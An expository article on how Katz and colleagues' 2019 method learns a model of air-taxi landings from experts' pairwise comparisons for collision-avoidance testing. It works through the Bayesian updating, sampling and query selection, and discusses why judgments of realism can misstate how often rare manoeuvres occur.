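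Each flight in a query takes the highest-scoring action at every step, with no random variation. The expert therefore judges the typical behaviour under each set of weights but does not see how much the finished model's flights will vary around it. Katz and colleagues leave queries with random variation to future work.

### Learning from an answer

If experts never made mistakes, each answer would simply rule out every set of weights that disagrees with it. But two sets of landings can look very similar, and people slip. Katz and colleagues therefore assume that the expert usually picks the set with the higher reward, and is more likely to do so when the difference is large. For sets of flights A and B and weights w,

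P(expert picks A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_w(A) − R_w(B)))),

where R_w(A) is the average reward of the flights in A under those weights. This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid. When the two rewards are equal, the expert picks A half the time. If A is ahead by 1 the probability is 73%, and if it is ahead by 3 it is 95%.

The formula comes from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) traces the formula to Luce's choice axiom, a mid-twentieth-century psychological theory of how people choose among options.

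Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each set of weights:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability before the answer. At the start, every point in the triangle is equally probable.

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, each with a probability of 50%. The first puts most of the weight on speed near the ground, and the second on jerk and acceleration. The expert sees set A, in which the air taxis brake hard and touch down gently, and set B, in which they brake less and touch down faster. All the figures are invented, and the example omits the terms for landing and flying backwards because they are the same for A and B.

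| | Jerk | Speed near the ground | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average score, set A | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Average score, set B | −2 | −4 | −1 |

Under the first weights, set A has a reward of 0.2 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1.8, and set B has −3.0. A's reward is 1.2 higher, so an expert with these weights would pick A with probability 0.77. Under the second weights, A has −2.7 and B has −1.8. A's reward is now 0.9 lower, and an expert with these weights would pick A with probability 0.29.

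The expert picks A. The first weights now have a probability of

(0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.29) = 0.73,

and the second have the remaining 0.27. If the expert picked A again in a second query with the same scores, the first weights would rise to 88%. If the expert picked B instead, they would fall to 46%. No answer eliminates either possibility, so later answers can correct a mistake.

How far one answer moves the probabilities depends on the scale of the scores. If every score in the example were ten times larger, the gaps would be 12 and −9 instead of 1.2 and −0.9, and a single choice of A would favour the first weights by more than 8,000 to 1. So when engineers choose the scale, they also decide how reliable to assume the expert is. Katz and colleagues warn that the definition of R_w can greatly affect how well the method works. They had to adjust their own definition because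 flights take different lengths of time to land.

### Sampling the plausible weights

The real triangle contains infinitely many sets of weights, so the computer can't update them one by one. With only three weights, it could use a grid. If each weight were a multiple of 0.01, there would be 4,851 combinations to check. But with twelve weights, the number used in an earlier study of collision avoidance, the same grid would have more than 100 trillion.

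Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids the grid by taking a random walk through the possible weights. The walk starts at some point in the triangle. At each step, the computer proposes a small random move and calculates how probable all the expert's answers so far would be under the new weights and under the old ones. If the new weights make the answers more probable, the walk moves there. If they make the answers less probable, it moves with a probability equal to the new figure divided by the old one. Otherwise it stays where it is, and the computer records the old point again. After many steps, the time spent in each part of the triangle is proportional to the probability of the weights there.

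We can check this on the two-candidate example after the first answer. The walk always accepts a move from the second weights to the first. It accepts a move from the first weights to the second with probability 0.29/0.77, or about 0.38. If the computer proposes a switch at every step, the walk will spend 1/(1 + 0.38) of its time at the first weights in the long run, or about 73%, which is the same figure we got from Bayes' rule.

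The calculation uses only ratios, so the computer never has to add up the probabilities of all possible weights, the hard part of applying Bayes' rule directly. Katz and colleagues use a version called adaptive Metropolis, which adjusts the size and direction of its steps to the region the walk has already covered.

The recorded points approximate the full distribution. They are spread across the triangle when many trade-offs are still plausible, and most of them lie close together once the answers have largely settled the weights. The computer draws the next pair of weights from these points, shows the expert another query, and runs the walk again with the new answer included. After the last query, it uses the points to make a final estimate of the three weights.

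### From scores to varied flights

With the final weights, value iteration gives one best action in every state. An air taxi that always took it would fly exactly the same way each time it started from the same state. A test distribution needs more variety than that, so Katz and colleagues turn the values of Q into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / sum over a′ of exp(λ Q(s, a′))

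The result is a stochastic policy, which gives every action some probability, with more for higher-scoring actions. The precision parameter λ sets how strongly the policy favors the best action. In the example above, braking scored 7 and holding speed scored 5. The air taxi brakes 55% of the time when λ is 0.1, 88% of the time when λ is 1, and almost always when λ is 3. The expert's answers do not determine λ, so the engineers have to choose it.

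To generate a flight, the computer picks a starting state, draws an action from these probabilities, calculates the next state and repeats until the air taxi lands. Sampling from a radar-based model works in much the same way, but its probability tables came from counts of what aircraft did, while these probabilities come from three weights, two fixed parameters and λ.

Softmax and the sigmoid are the same formula when there are two options and λ is 1. Both are forms of what *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) calls the Boltzmann noisily-rational model, in which people approximately maximise a reward and choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The method uses the sigmoid's randomness to represent an expert's mistakes in comparing plots, but the stochastic policy's randomness to represent real differences between landings. So evidence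 that the formula describes how people answer questions would not show that it describes how air taxis fly.

The softmax probabilities also depend on how the engineers list the actions. Suppose they split braking in the example into two almost identical settings, each with a score of 7. When λ is 0.1, the total probability of braking rises from 55% to 71%, although the scores haven't changed. The simulated air taxis choose from 16 accelerations on a coarse grid, so the spacing of the grid affects how often they brake.

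### Adding the other aircraft

An encounter needs a second aircraft as well as the air taxi. Katz and colleagues chose an uncorrelated model, with a separate path for each aircraft, because there are no data on how air taxis behave close to other traffic. Separate paths also let engineers reuse existing models of the aircraft an air taxi may meet, including helicopters, light aeroplanes and both hobbyist and commercial drones. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) notes that the newer Lincoln Laboratory models are divided into single-engine aeroplanes, multi-engine aeroplanes and rotorcraft, so engineers can choose the type to match the location.

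Suppose the test covers a rooftop landing pad near a hospital. The engineer could draw a landing from the stochastic policy and a helicopter flight from a rotorcraft model, position them so they pass close together, and run the collision avoidance system on the pair. Repeating this with new draws gives as many encounters as the test needs.

The simulated air taxi's state has no variable for other traffic, so traffic can't affect its descent. The simulation would therefore be a poor fit for a busy pad where a controller or an automated service arranges the arrivals.

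The generator also needs starting states. In radar-based models, Katz, Moss and colleagues explain, these come from a separate network learned from the recorded tracks. In the 2019 method, they come from an initial distribution that the expert's answers do not change. The expert's comparisons may teach the model how an air taxi that arrives fast would slow down, but they can't show what share of air taxis arrive fast. That share can matter as much to the failure rate as the share of steep approaches.

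The 2025 survey by Katz, Moss and colleagues cites the 2019 paper as the encounter model for urban air mobility, and as its example of relying on expert knowledge when there is too little data on a new type of aircraft.

### From what people want to what will happen

Katz and colleagues took most of the mathematics from research on learning what people want. Sadigh and colleagues wanted to learn how a person would like a car or robot to behave. Drivers can demonstrate how they drive, but not how they want their car to drive, as Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. People also find it hard to score a manoeuvre precisely. Choosing between two options is easier, so Sadigh and colleagues showed people two trajectories for a car and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to learn the weights of five terms: keeping on the road, keeping in lane, speed, heading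 and avoiding collisions.

The argument against using demonstrations is even simpler for air taxis, because there were hardly any landings to record. Katz and colleagues kept the sigmoid, the Bayesian update and the random walk, but changed the queries to compare whole policies and held some of the parameters fixed.

The second precursor comes from aviation. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*, Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer (2015) used comparisons to help tune ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Extra warnings can prevent a few more collisions but reduce pilots' trust, so engineers have to decide how much each goal matters. Kochenderfer later co-wrote the air-taxi paper.

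*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) gives a fuller account. In a small trial, the engineers first guessed a weight of 0.99 for near mid-air collisions and 0.01 for advisories. After an expert had compared some designs, the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. These weights measure the importance of meeting a target for each quantity, so the expert was not equating an advisory with a near mid-air collision. The main study used twelve performance measures. Lepird's team showed five designs to the FAA, a European air traffic research programme, possible manufacturers and pilots' associations, and asked which they preferred. The reviewers also commented that one measure needed improvement, and its weight rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

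Lepird used a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the sigmoid, and allowed people to answer that they had no preference. The method otherwise worked the same way, inferring weights from comparisons. The designs improved afterwards, but Lepird was cautious about this result because the second round of optimisation had started where the first one ended and would probably have made progress anyway.

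In both of these earlier projects, the people answering were the authority on the question. If pilots' associations wanted fewer unnecessary warnings, that preference was what the engineers set out to learn. Katz and colleagues instead asked experts which landing looks more realistic. The answer depends on what future air traffic will be like, so an expert can be sincere and consistent but still wrong.

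In the sigmoid model, an answer is therefore an error only if it conflicts with the expert's own weights, such as a slip over two similar plots. Further answers can correct such slips. But if a helicopter pilot wrongly expects air taxis to brake like helicopters, every answer will fit that expectation. The method will accurately recover the pilot's wrong weights, which will appear more certain as the pilot answers more questions.

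Disagreement about realism also differs from disagreement about preferences. Two passengers can want their cars to drive differently, and each car can follow its own passenger's preferences. Katz, Maleki and colleagues model such differences. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare trajectories and used a neural network to add a term to each driver's reward function, which improved predictions of 14 drivers' answers by 2% to 21%. But if two experts disagree about how most air taxis will brake, at least one of them is wrong, and a separate model for each would leave the engineers with two failure rates and no way to choose between them.

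Checking the result is also harder. Sadigh could ask people to rate the driving that the learned weights produced, and the sponsors of ACAS X could say whether they liked the new designs. The expert could similarly review the generated landings, but that would only show whether the model matches the expert's judgment. Checking whether it matches how air taxis land requires recorded landings. Katz and colleagues had none, so they tested their procedure on a simulated expert whose weights they had chosen.

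## Choosing the questions and coping with wrong answers

An expert can answer only a few dozen queries in a short session, and many queries would yield far less than the one bit of information an answer can carry. The expert can only guess when two sets of landings look almost the same, and the computer could have predicted the answer when one set looks worse under every plausible set of weights. Suppose an expert would pick set A with probability 0.95 under one set of weights and 0.94 under another, and both sets of weights are equally probable. After the expert picks A, their probabilities are 50.3% and 49.7%, so the engineers have learned almost nothing about which weights are right.

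### Picking the next pair

Before each query, the computer has a collection of candidate weights, which are the points that the random walk recorded. Katz and colleagues tested two rules for picking a pair of candidates to compare. The distance rule looks for two that are both probable and far apart. It picks the pair that maximises

p(w_i) × p(w_j) + μ × ‖w_i − w_j‖

Here p(w) measures how densely the candidates cluster around w, and ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between w_i and w_j. The engineers choose μ, which sets how much weight the distance gets.

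Suppose candidates P and Q lie close together where the density is 10, and R lies further out where the density is 4 (invented figures).

| Pair | Product of densities | Distance | Score, μ = 0 | Score, μ = 100 | Score, μ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 100 | 0.05 | 100 | 105 | 125 |
| P and R | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 90 | 290 |

When μ is low, the computer compares P with Q and the expert sees two nearly identical sets of landings, but when μ is 500, it compares P with R. The balance between distance and the product also shifts during a session. At the start, the candidates are spread evenly, so distance determines the choice and the computer compares weights from near the corners of the triangle. As the answers draw the candidates together, distances shrink and densities rise, so the product has more influence.

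Katz and colleagues ran five trials at each of several values of μ. Performance was poor at low values, then improved and levelled off at around 500, which they used from then on. They could tune μ this way because they knew the correct weights, which engineers working with a real expert would not know. A value of 500 may also be a poor choice for a problem with more weights, where densities have a different scale.

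The halving rule adapts Q-Eval, an earlier algorithm for experts whose answers never conflict. Suppose 16 sets of weights remain, and each answer rules out every set that disagrees with it. If 15 of them predict the same answer to a question, the expert will probably give that answer, which leaves 15 sets. If they split eight and eight, either answer leaves eight, and three more such questions leave one. At that rate, 13 questions could identify one of the 4,851 combinations on a grid with steps of 0.01.

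To find an even split, the computer draws a plane halfway between every pair of candidates, separating the weights closer to one from those closer to the other. It keeps the planes that pass nearest to the average of all the candidates and counts how many candidates lie on each side. The pair whose plane splits the candidates most evenly becomes the next query. An answer makes the candidates that disagree with it less probable but, unlike in Q-Eval, doesn't delete them.

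The halfway plane only approximates how the answers would divide the candidates, because an expert compares landings, not weights. Suppose the two sets of weights from the earlier example, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for jerk, speed near the ground and acceleration, produced landings A and B. An expert with weights (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) is closer to the first set, so the halving rule would count this expert as choosing A. But these weights give A a reward of −2.6 and B a reward of −2.3, so the expert would pick B slightly more often. An exact count would require solving the Markov decision process for every candidate. With 1,000 candidates at seven seconds each, that would take about two hours per query.

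### Tests with a simulated expert

The 2019 tests used a hidden reward function to simulate the expert. For every query, the simulated expert chose the set of landings with the higher reward, and the algorithm had to recover the function's weights from these choices.

Katz and colleagues measured progress by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

cosine similarity = (w · w_true) / (‖w‖ × ‖w_true‖), averaged over the candidates

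An exact match scores 1. Scores start high because the weights are all positive, so any two sets of weights point in broadly the same direction. If the three hidden weights were equal, candidates spread evenly over the triangle would average 0.84 before the first query. An estimate can also score near 1 and still have a sizeable error. If the hidden weights were (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), an estimate of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) would score 0.98, although its penalty for jerk is 50% too large.

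Both rules converged after about 40 queries. The distance rule approached the hidden weights faster, though Katz and colleagues had tuned it on the same problem. With both rules, the remaining candidates were centred near the hidden weights after 80 queries.

An ordinary desktop processor took under 15 seconds to prepare each query, and Katz and colleagues estimate that 40 queries would take an expert about 15 minutes. The expert would spend up to ten of those minutes waiting, which leaves about seven seconds to study each pair of plots and choose. They note that running the calculations in parallel would shorten the wait.

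These results show that the algorithm can recover weights of the assumed form from answers that follow from such weights, but not that pilots judge landings by jerk, speed near the ground and acceleration, or that the resulting flights match those of real air taxis. Katz and colleagues describe the flights as realistic but report no pilot ratings of them.

The tests also don't establish how much the flights should vary. To illustrate the precision parameter λ, Katz and colleagues plotted 20 landings at each of several settings, all from the same starting state and with the hidden weights instead of learned ones. The setting can greatly affect a failure rate, as the earlier braking example suggests.

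### Random mistakes and shared ones

Katz and colleagues imitated human error by making the simulated expert answer wrongly at random at a fixed rate, and again averaged the results over five trials. With 10% wrong answers, the algorithm did almost as well as before. With 20%, it learned noticeably more slowly but still came close to the hidden weights after about 40 queries. With 30%, it no longer approached them.

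The sigmoid may help to explain why performance collapses between 20% and 30%. If the better set of landings is always ahead by 3 under the hidden weights, the formula gives a right answer a probability of 95%. A rival set of weights that scored every pair as equal would give every answer a probability of 50%. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the hidden weights by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each wrong answer divides them by more than 10. One mistake therefore cancels between three and four right answers, and if more than about 21% of the answers are wrong, the odds eventually favour the rival weights. No weights in the triangle would score every pair as equal, and other gaps would give other limits. But the formula gives mistakes on easy queries a very low probability, so each one greatly reduces the odds in favour of the hidden weights.

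Katz and colleagues call their error model conservative, or probably harsher than reality, because their simulated expert is as likely to slip on an obvious pair as on a close one, while a person would slip mostly on close ones. This is a fair point about slips, but errors that experts share are harder to deal with. If five experts each answer 20% of queries wrongly, at random and independently, a majority vote will be wrong on only 6%. If all five misjudge the same landings because they trained in helicopters, the majority will be wrong as often as any one of them.

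An expert who misjudges only very fast arrivals might give few wrong answers overall, but those could be the landings on which the collision avoidance system fails. More queries would not help, just as they would not with a single mistaken pilot. The 20% limit does not apply either, because the tests contained no errors of this kind.

### Deciding what to score

The reward function can reflect an expert's judgment only if it scores the features the expert looks at. Katz and colleagues, like earlier researchers, say these features are difficult to choose, and they leave better ways of choosing them to future work.

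Suppose a pilot expects air taxis to pause in a hover at 20 feet before touching down. None of the three learned weights rewards a hover. The pilot would tend to pick the slower landings, so the algorithm would raise the weight on speed near the ground, and the finished model would produce slow landings with no hover. The 2019 tests could not reveal this kind of gap because the hidden reward function used the same features as the algorithm. With a real expert, engineers could set some answers aside and check how well the learned weights predict them. If the pilot answers repeated queries consistently but the weights predict the answers poorly, the reward function is probably missing something.

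Another approach is to give the algorithm many features and let it select the ones that matter. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated fast jets. With help from engineers, they defined 30 features, including altitude, roll, g-force and thrust. They used a reward tree instead of a weighted sum. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no rules that sorts each moment of a flight into one of about 20 groups, each with its own reward.

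The program builds the tree from pairwise comparisons of flights. It first gives every flight a score that fits the pattern of choices. Then it adds rules one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the fewest choices wrongly predicted. The reward for each group is an average of the flights' scores, weighted by how long each flight spent in that group. Finally, the program removes rules that contribute too little.

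In one task, a jet had to chase another that was flying erratically. The hidden formula rewarded a distance of 20 units, a clear line of sight and an upright aircraft, and it heavily penalised any altitude below 50. The best tree captured the altitude limit, and jets controlled by the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree did not capture the ideal distance, because none of its rules used a distance below 43. It also included features that the formula did not use.

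An engineer can find such faults by reading the rules, which is not possible with a neural network. A model with three weights is just as easy to read, but a weighted sum includes a limit only if someone adds one, as Katz and colleagues did with their 50-foot threshold. Readability also matters for acceptance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023) reports that two standards bodies, RTCA and ASTM, stressed the need for understandable encounter models because engineers use them to evaluate safety-critical systems.

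The trees performed slightly worse than neural networks. Bewley and colleagues measured how much of the hidden formula's advantage over flying at random was lost when the jet flew by a learned reward instead. In the median run, trees lost 4% to 12%, depending on the task, and neural networks lost about 1% or less.

Trees also need more answers than three weights do. The main tests used 1,000 comparisons, although performance dropped little with a quarter as many. At seven seconds each, 250 answers would take about half an hour and 1,000 about two hours. The program didn't select its queries carefully. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, an earlier version of the work, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared each new flight with randomly chosen earlier ones and found this satisfactory. Random pairs may be good enough when hundreds of answers are available, but Bewley and colleagues suggest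 that better-chosen queries might have revealed the ideal distance in the chase.

The results for random errors resemble those of the 2019 paper, with performance holding up until about 20% of answers were wrong. Bewley and colleagues also tested a systematic error, in which the simulated expert gave less weight to the earlier parts of a flight, and both trees and neural networks still performed well. This is somewhat reassuring about inattentive judges, but it is less relevant to a pilot with a mistaken idea of how air taxis fly, because the simulated expert still applied the correct formula to whatever it took into account.

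These experiments share the main limitation of the 2019 tests, which is that the answers came from formulas whose quantities were all among the 30 features. Bewley and colleagues considered testing with real pilots too costly and complicated for a first trial and left it to future work. They also propose learning a separate tree for each expert to make biases and inconsistencies easier to spot. Comparing the trees would expose disagreements, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

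### What became of the air-taxi model

The main American catalogue of encounter models has an entry for air taxis, but it describes a different model. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, this model draws features of a flight at random and then solves an optimisation problem to find the aircraft's position at each moment. The features include the starting altitude and the angle of descent, so someone has to set the share of steep approaches directly. Unless the user picks a type of flight, such as an ordinary landing or a vertical descent, the program chooses among the types with equal probability. The laboratory's download page is titled *Preliminary Urban Air Mobility Model*.

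At least one safety study cites the 2019 paper. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) asked whether a collision avoidance system for helicopters and air taxis should tell pilots to speed up or slow down. They cite the 2019 paper alongside other sources when introducing their three sets of encounters, but do not attribute any set to it, so it is unclear whether they used the learning method.

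In one of the three sets, one aircraft hovers, and the researchers drew the direction of the other aircraft uniformly from all angles to get a variety of encounters. In this set, speed advisories alone left 21% of the risk of a near mid-air collision, while climb and descend advisories left 3%. A difference that large probably doesn't depend on the exact proportions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that the study directly informed RTCA's decision to leave speed advisories out of the system.

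In another large simulation, described in *Encounter Generation, Simulation, and Analysis*, Adami, Calhoun and colleagues (2021) tested ACAS Xr, the collision avoidance system for helicopters and air taxis. They combined passenger air-taxi flight paths from Virginia Tech with 21 days of traffic data from southern California. Encounters were rare when the flights kept their original times, so the team started all the flights at the same moment and obtained about 3.5 million encounters. This produces many tests but discards information about how often the aircraft would be in the same place at the same time.

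None of these studies compares learned landings with real ones, and the discussion of encounter models in the 2025 survey by Katz, Moss and colleagues mentions no such comparison. Flight tests of ACAS Xr have not provided one either. The aircraft in a series of tests that NASA completed in October 2023 were crewed helicopters (Rorie and Smith, 2024, *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*).

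Records from EHang's sightseeing flights in Hefei might allow a partial check, since they could show how an air taxi slows down over its last 50 feet. But a pilot has to answer the queries first, because the only weights in the 2019 paper are ones the researchers chose for the demonstration.

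## From "more realistic" to "how often"

A pairwise query ranks two behaviours, but a failure rate depends on how often each occurs. An expert who knows that most air taxis will approach at a shallow angle will pick the shallow approach as more realistic whether steep approaches make up 5% of traffic or 49%. With the figures from the earlier steep-approach example, the failure rate would be about eight times as high at 49% as at 5%.

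Suppose three kinds of landing make up 90%, 9% and 1% of traffic, and an expert compares each pair once, always picking the more common kind. The most common kind wins twice, the next wins once and the rarest never wins. Shares of 40%, 35% and 25% would produce the same answers, so the answers give the ranking but not the shares.

An expert who is sure that ordinary approaches are more common than steep ones has no reason to pick the steep one even once, so the expert's answers don't show how much more common ordinary approaches are. Engineers could work out the shares from the answers if experts picked the ordinary approach 19 times out of 20 because it is 19 times as common. The sigmoid in the 2019 method relies on a similar link between how often an expert picks the lower-scoring set of flights and how far its score is below the other set's.

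Computer scientists have tried to recover whole probability distributions from comparisons. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, fitted a flexible model to the answers of simulated experts. The model tended to concentrate probability in one place or spread it out without limit, so they had to add an assumption to prevent this. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports a good match to a known distribution after 200 comparisons. Both methods treat an answer as the expert's view of which option is more probable, but a pilot who is asked about realism may be judging something other than probability.

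### What the precision parameter changes

The difference between order and frequency is clearest in the precision parameter λ, which sets how consistently the simulated air taxi takes its highest-scoring action. When two actions' scores differ by 1, the softmax formula gives the lower-scoring one a probability of 1/(1 + exp(λ)). The last column of this table gives the probability that an air taxi takes the lower-scoring action at three such choices in a row, which might be what it takes to defeat a collision avoidance system.

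| λ | Lesser action, one choice | Lesser action, three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 in 51 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1 in 3.3 million |

As λ increases from 1 to 5, the frequency of a single lesser action falls by a factor of 40, and the frequency of three in a row falls by a factor of about 65,000. The ranking of the actions does not change.

In the 2019 method, engineers set λ only after the expert has finished answering. They can't use the answers to choose λ because the flights in a query include no random variation. Changing λ only multiplies every score by the same positive number, which leaves the best action unchanged. The three learned weights must sum to 1, which fixes the units of the scores but gives no information about how much real landings vary.

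Katz and colleagues propose to fix this by having the expert look at flights that do vary. The algorithm would then need a new way to score a set of flights, based on how likely they are under given values of the weights and λ. The expert's answer could shift the estimate of λ as well as the weights.

This would correct gross errors. If each plot contains 20 flights and each flight faces the choice once, about five flights will take the lesser action when λ is 1, and usually none will when λ is 5. An expert can see that difference. But 20 flights can't show much about rare behaviour. At λ = 7 the lesser action has a probability of 0.09%, about a seventh of its probability at λ = 5. In 86% of queries comparing those two settings, neither plot would contain a lesser action, so the expert would have no basis for choosing between them.

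### Why comparisons favour the typical

Showing random flights also exposes a problem with asking which plot is more realistic, because experts may reject a plot for including a rare but real event. If one real landing in 20 includes sudden, late braking, perhaps because the pilot misjudged the wind, a faithful plot of 20 flights would contain about one such landing. An expert comparing it with a plot of 20 smooth landings may well mistake the odd track for a fault in the simulation and choose the smooth plot. After enough such answers, the model would contain no late braking, and a collision avoidance system that fails only during late braking would appear never to fail.

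Developers of AI models have seen something similar when they train on people's comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research finding that people tend to favour responses a language model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A system that learned these preferences perfectly would keep the bias towards conventional answers, so collecting more comparisons would not remove it. Training on preferences can also make image generators' output less varied. When *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several generators for variety of tone, one preference-trained version received 7.7% of the votes, while the base model without that training received 26.7%.

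*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models whose output was too varied. Further training on examples brought both these models and those with too little variety closer to the right amount. This correction requires real examples that show how much variety is right, and for air taxis those would be the missing flight records.

### Plausible and probable

People's judgments of what is typical can differ from their judgments of what is common. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of Stanford students which was more representative of a female student there, weighing between 124 and 125 pounds or weighing more than 135 pounds, and 68% chose the narrow range. They asked another group which of the two described more women, and 78% chose the heavier range. Both answers are sensible, because the narrow range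 is near the average and so better represents the typical student, but few people fall within any one-pound range.

Like that one-pound band, a textbook approach at the textbook speed may look more realistic than any other single landing yet make up a small share of all landings.

People can also judge a trait typical of a group because it is distinctive, even if it is rare. In another of the pair's questions, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, while 83% of a different group said that more actresses voted Democratic. Repeated divorce fitted the stereotype because people thought it more common among actresses than among other women. Vertical descents similarly distinguish air taxis from aeroplanes, so an expert might pick them as the most typical air-taxi landings even if operators usually avoid them to save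 battery power. A test distribution built from comparisons of realism could include a manoeuvre too often or too rarely, and engineers could not tell which from the answers.

In their best-known experiments, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether such impressions also distort explicit judgments of probability. They relied on the conjunction rule, which holds whatever the facts are: two things can't both be true more often than either one of them is. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and campaigned against discrimination, and asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable than the first, but 85% of the students chose it.

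Experts also made this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians short case descriptions and lists of symptoms to rank by probability. In one case, a patient had a blood clot in the lung, for which partial paralysis is an odd symptom and shortness of breath a common one. On average across five cases, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an odd and a common symptom as more probable than the odd symptom alone. Their probability rankings almost matched another group's rankings of how representative the symptoms were.

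The experiment closest to scenario building took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although any break in relations after an invasion would also count as a break in relations for the first group. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe. Experts might likewise assign too high a probability to a safety test scenario with a clear cause, such as a gust followed by a late correction.

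Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, reply that the people in these experiments gave sensible answers to a different question. The word "probable" has many everyday meanings, including plausible and believable. A reader who receives a long description of Linda assumes that it is relevant, which it is only if the question is about how well each option fits her. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain "probability" in the Linda problem to someone with limited German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 15 of the 18 students had broken the conjunction rule. When they instead asked 20 students how many of 200 women were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of the students broke the rule.

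Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. Their students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second estimate was higher than the first in 65% of cases. This fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when students also estimated how many were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that counting individuals makes the overlap between groups visible, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that "how many" has only one meaning.

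Ambiguous wording can't explain every error, since 65% of students broke the conjunction rule when they bet real money on sequences of dice rolls, in a problem that didn't use the word "probability". Asking for counts doesn't always help either. In one study that Hertwig and Gigerenzer review, 85% of answers to probability questions and 81% of answers to frequency questions broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

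Both sides of the dispute accept that people who are asked about probability often answer with a judgment of fit, and this matters more for the air-taxi method than their disagreement does. The 2019 query doesn't mention probability. Experts choose what looks more realistic, so an expert who picks the typical landing has answered correctly, and the engineers make the mistake if they treat that answer as a frequency. The pairwise format may add to the problem because it has experts rank two options. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that people break the conjunction rule about 30 percentage points more often when they rank options than when they estimate a number for each.

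Engineers could instead ask, "Of 100 landings at this pad, how many would brake this late?" The experiments show that such questions lead to fewer contradictions, but not that the numbers are accurate.

### Fixing the scale with known frequencies

Nuclear engineers faced the same gap between ranking and frequency after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which human error played a part. Risk studies needed the probability that an operator would make a given mistake, but there were too few records to estimate it by counting. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how to get these probabilities from paired comparisons and the known frequencies of a few errors.

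Several experts compare the errors in pairs and say which is more likely. Analysts then convert the level of agreement into a distance using a theory the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The theory assumes that each expert's impression of an error's likelihood varies at random along a bell curve, so experts disagree more often about errors that are closer in likelihood. If 16 of 19 experts say that A is more likely than B, the analysts place A one unit above B. An even split gives a distance of zero. The method requires some disagreement, because the formula would give an infinite distance if all 19 agreed.

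The result is a scale like a thermometer without numbers, where the distances mean something but the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary. Seaver and Stillwell convert it to probabilities with

log p = a × s + b,

where s is an error's position on the scale and p its probability. Two errors with known probabilities, called anchors, are enough to determine a and b.

For example, on a scale where higher values mean rarer errors, one anchor might sit at 1 and happen 1 time in 100, while the other sits at 4 and happens 1 time in 100,000. The base-10 logarithms of those probabilities are −2 and −5. Three steps on the scale lower the logarithm by three, so a = −1 and b = −1. An error at 2.5 then has a log probability of −3.5, or a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

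The answer depends heavily on the anchors and on the formula. If the rarer anchor really happens 1 time in 10,000, the estimate for the error at 2.5 becomes 1 in 1,000, about three times the earlier figure. The discrepancy grows beyond the anchors, reaching a factor of about 30 for an error at 5.5. Seaver and Stillwell therefore recommend anchors near the two ends of the scale, and more than two if possible. If the probability, rather than its logarithm, fell in a straight line between the original anchors, the error at 2.5 would have a probability of 50 in 10,000. Earlier research favours the logarithm, but Seaver and Stillwell note that other curves are possible.

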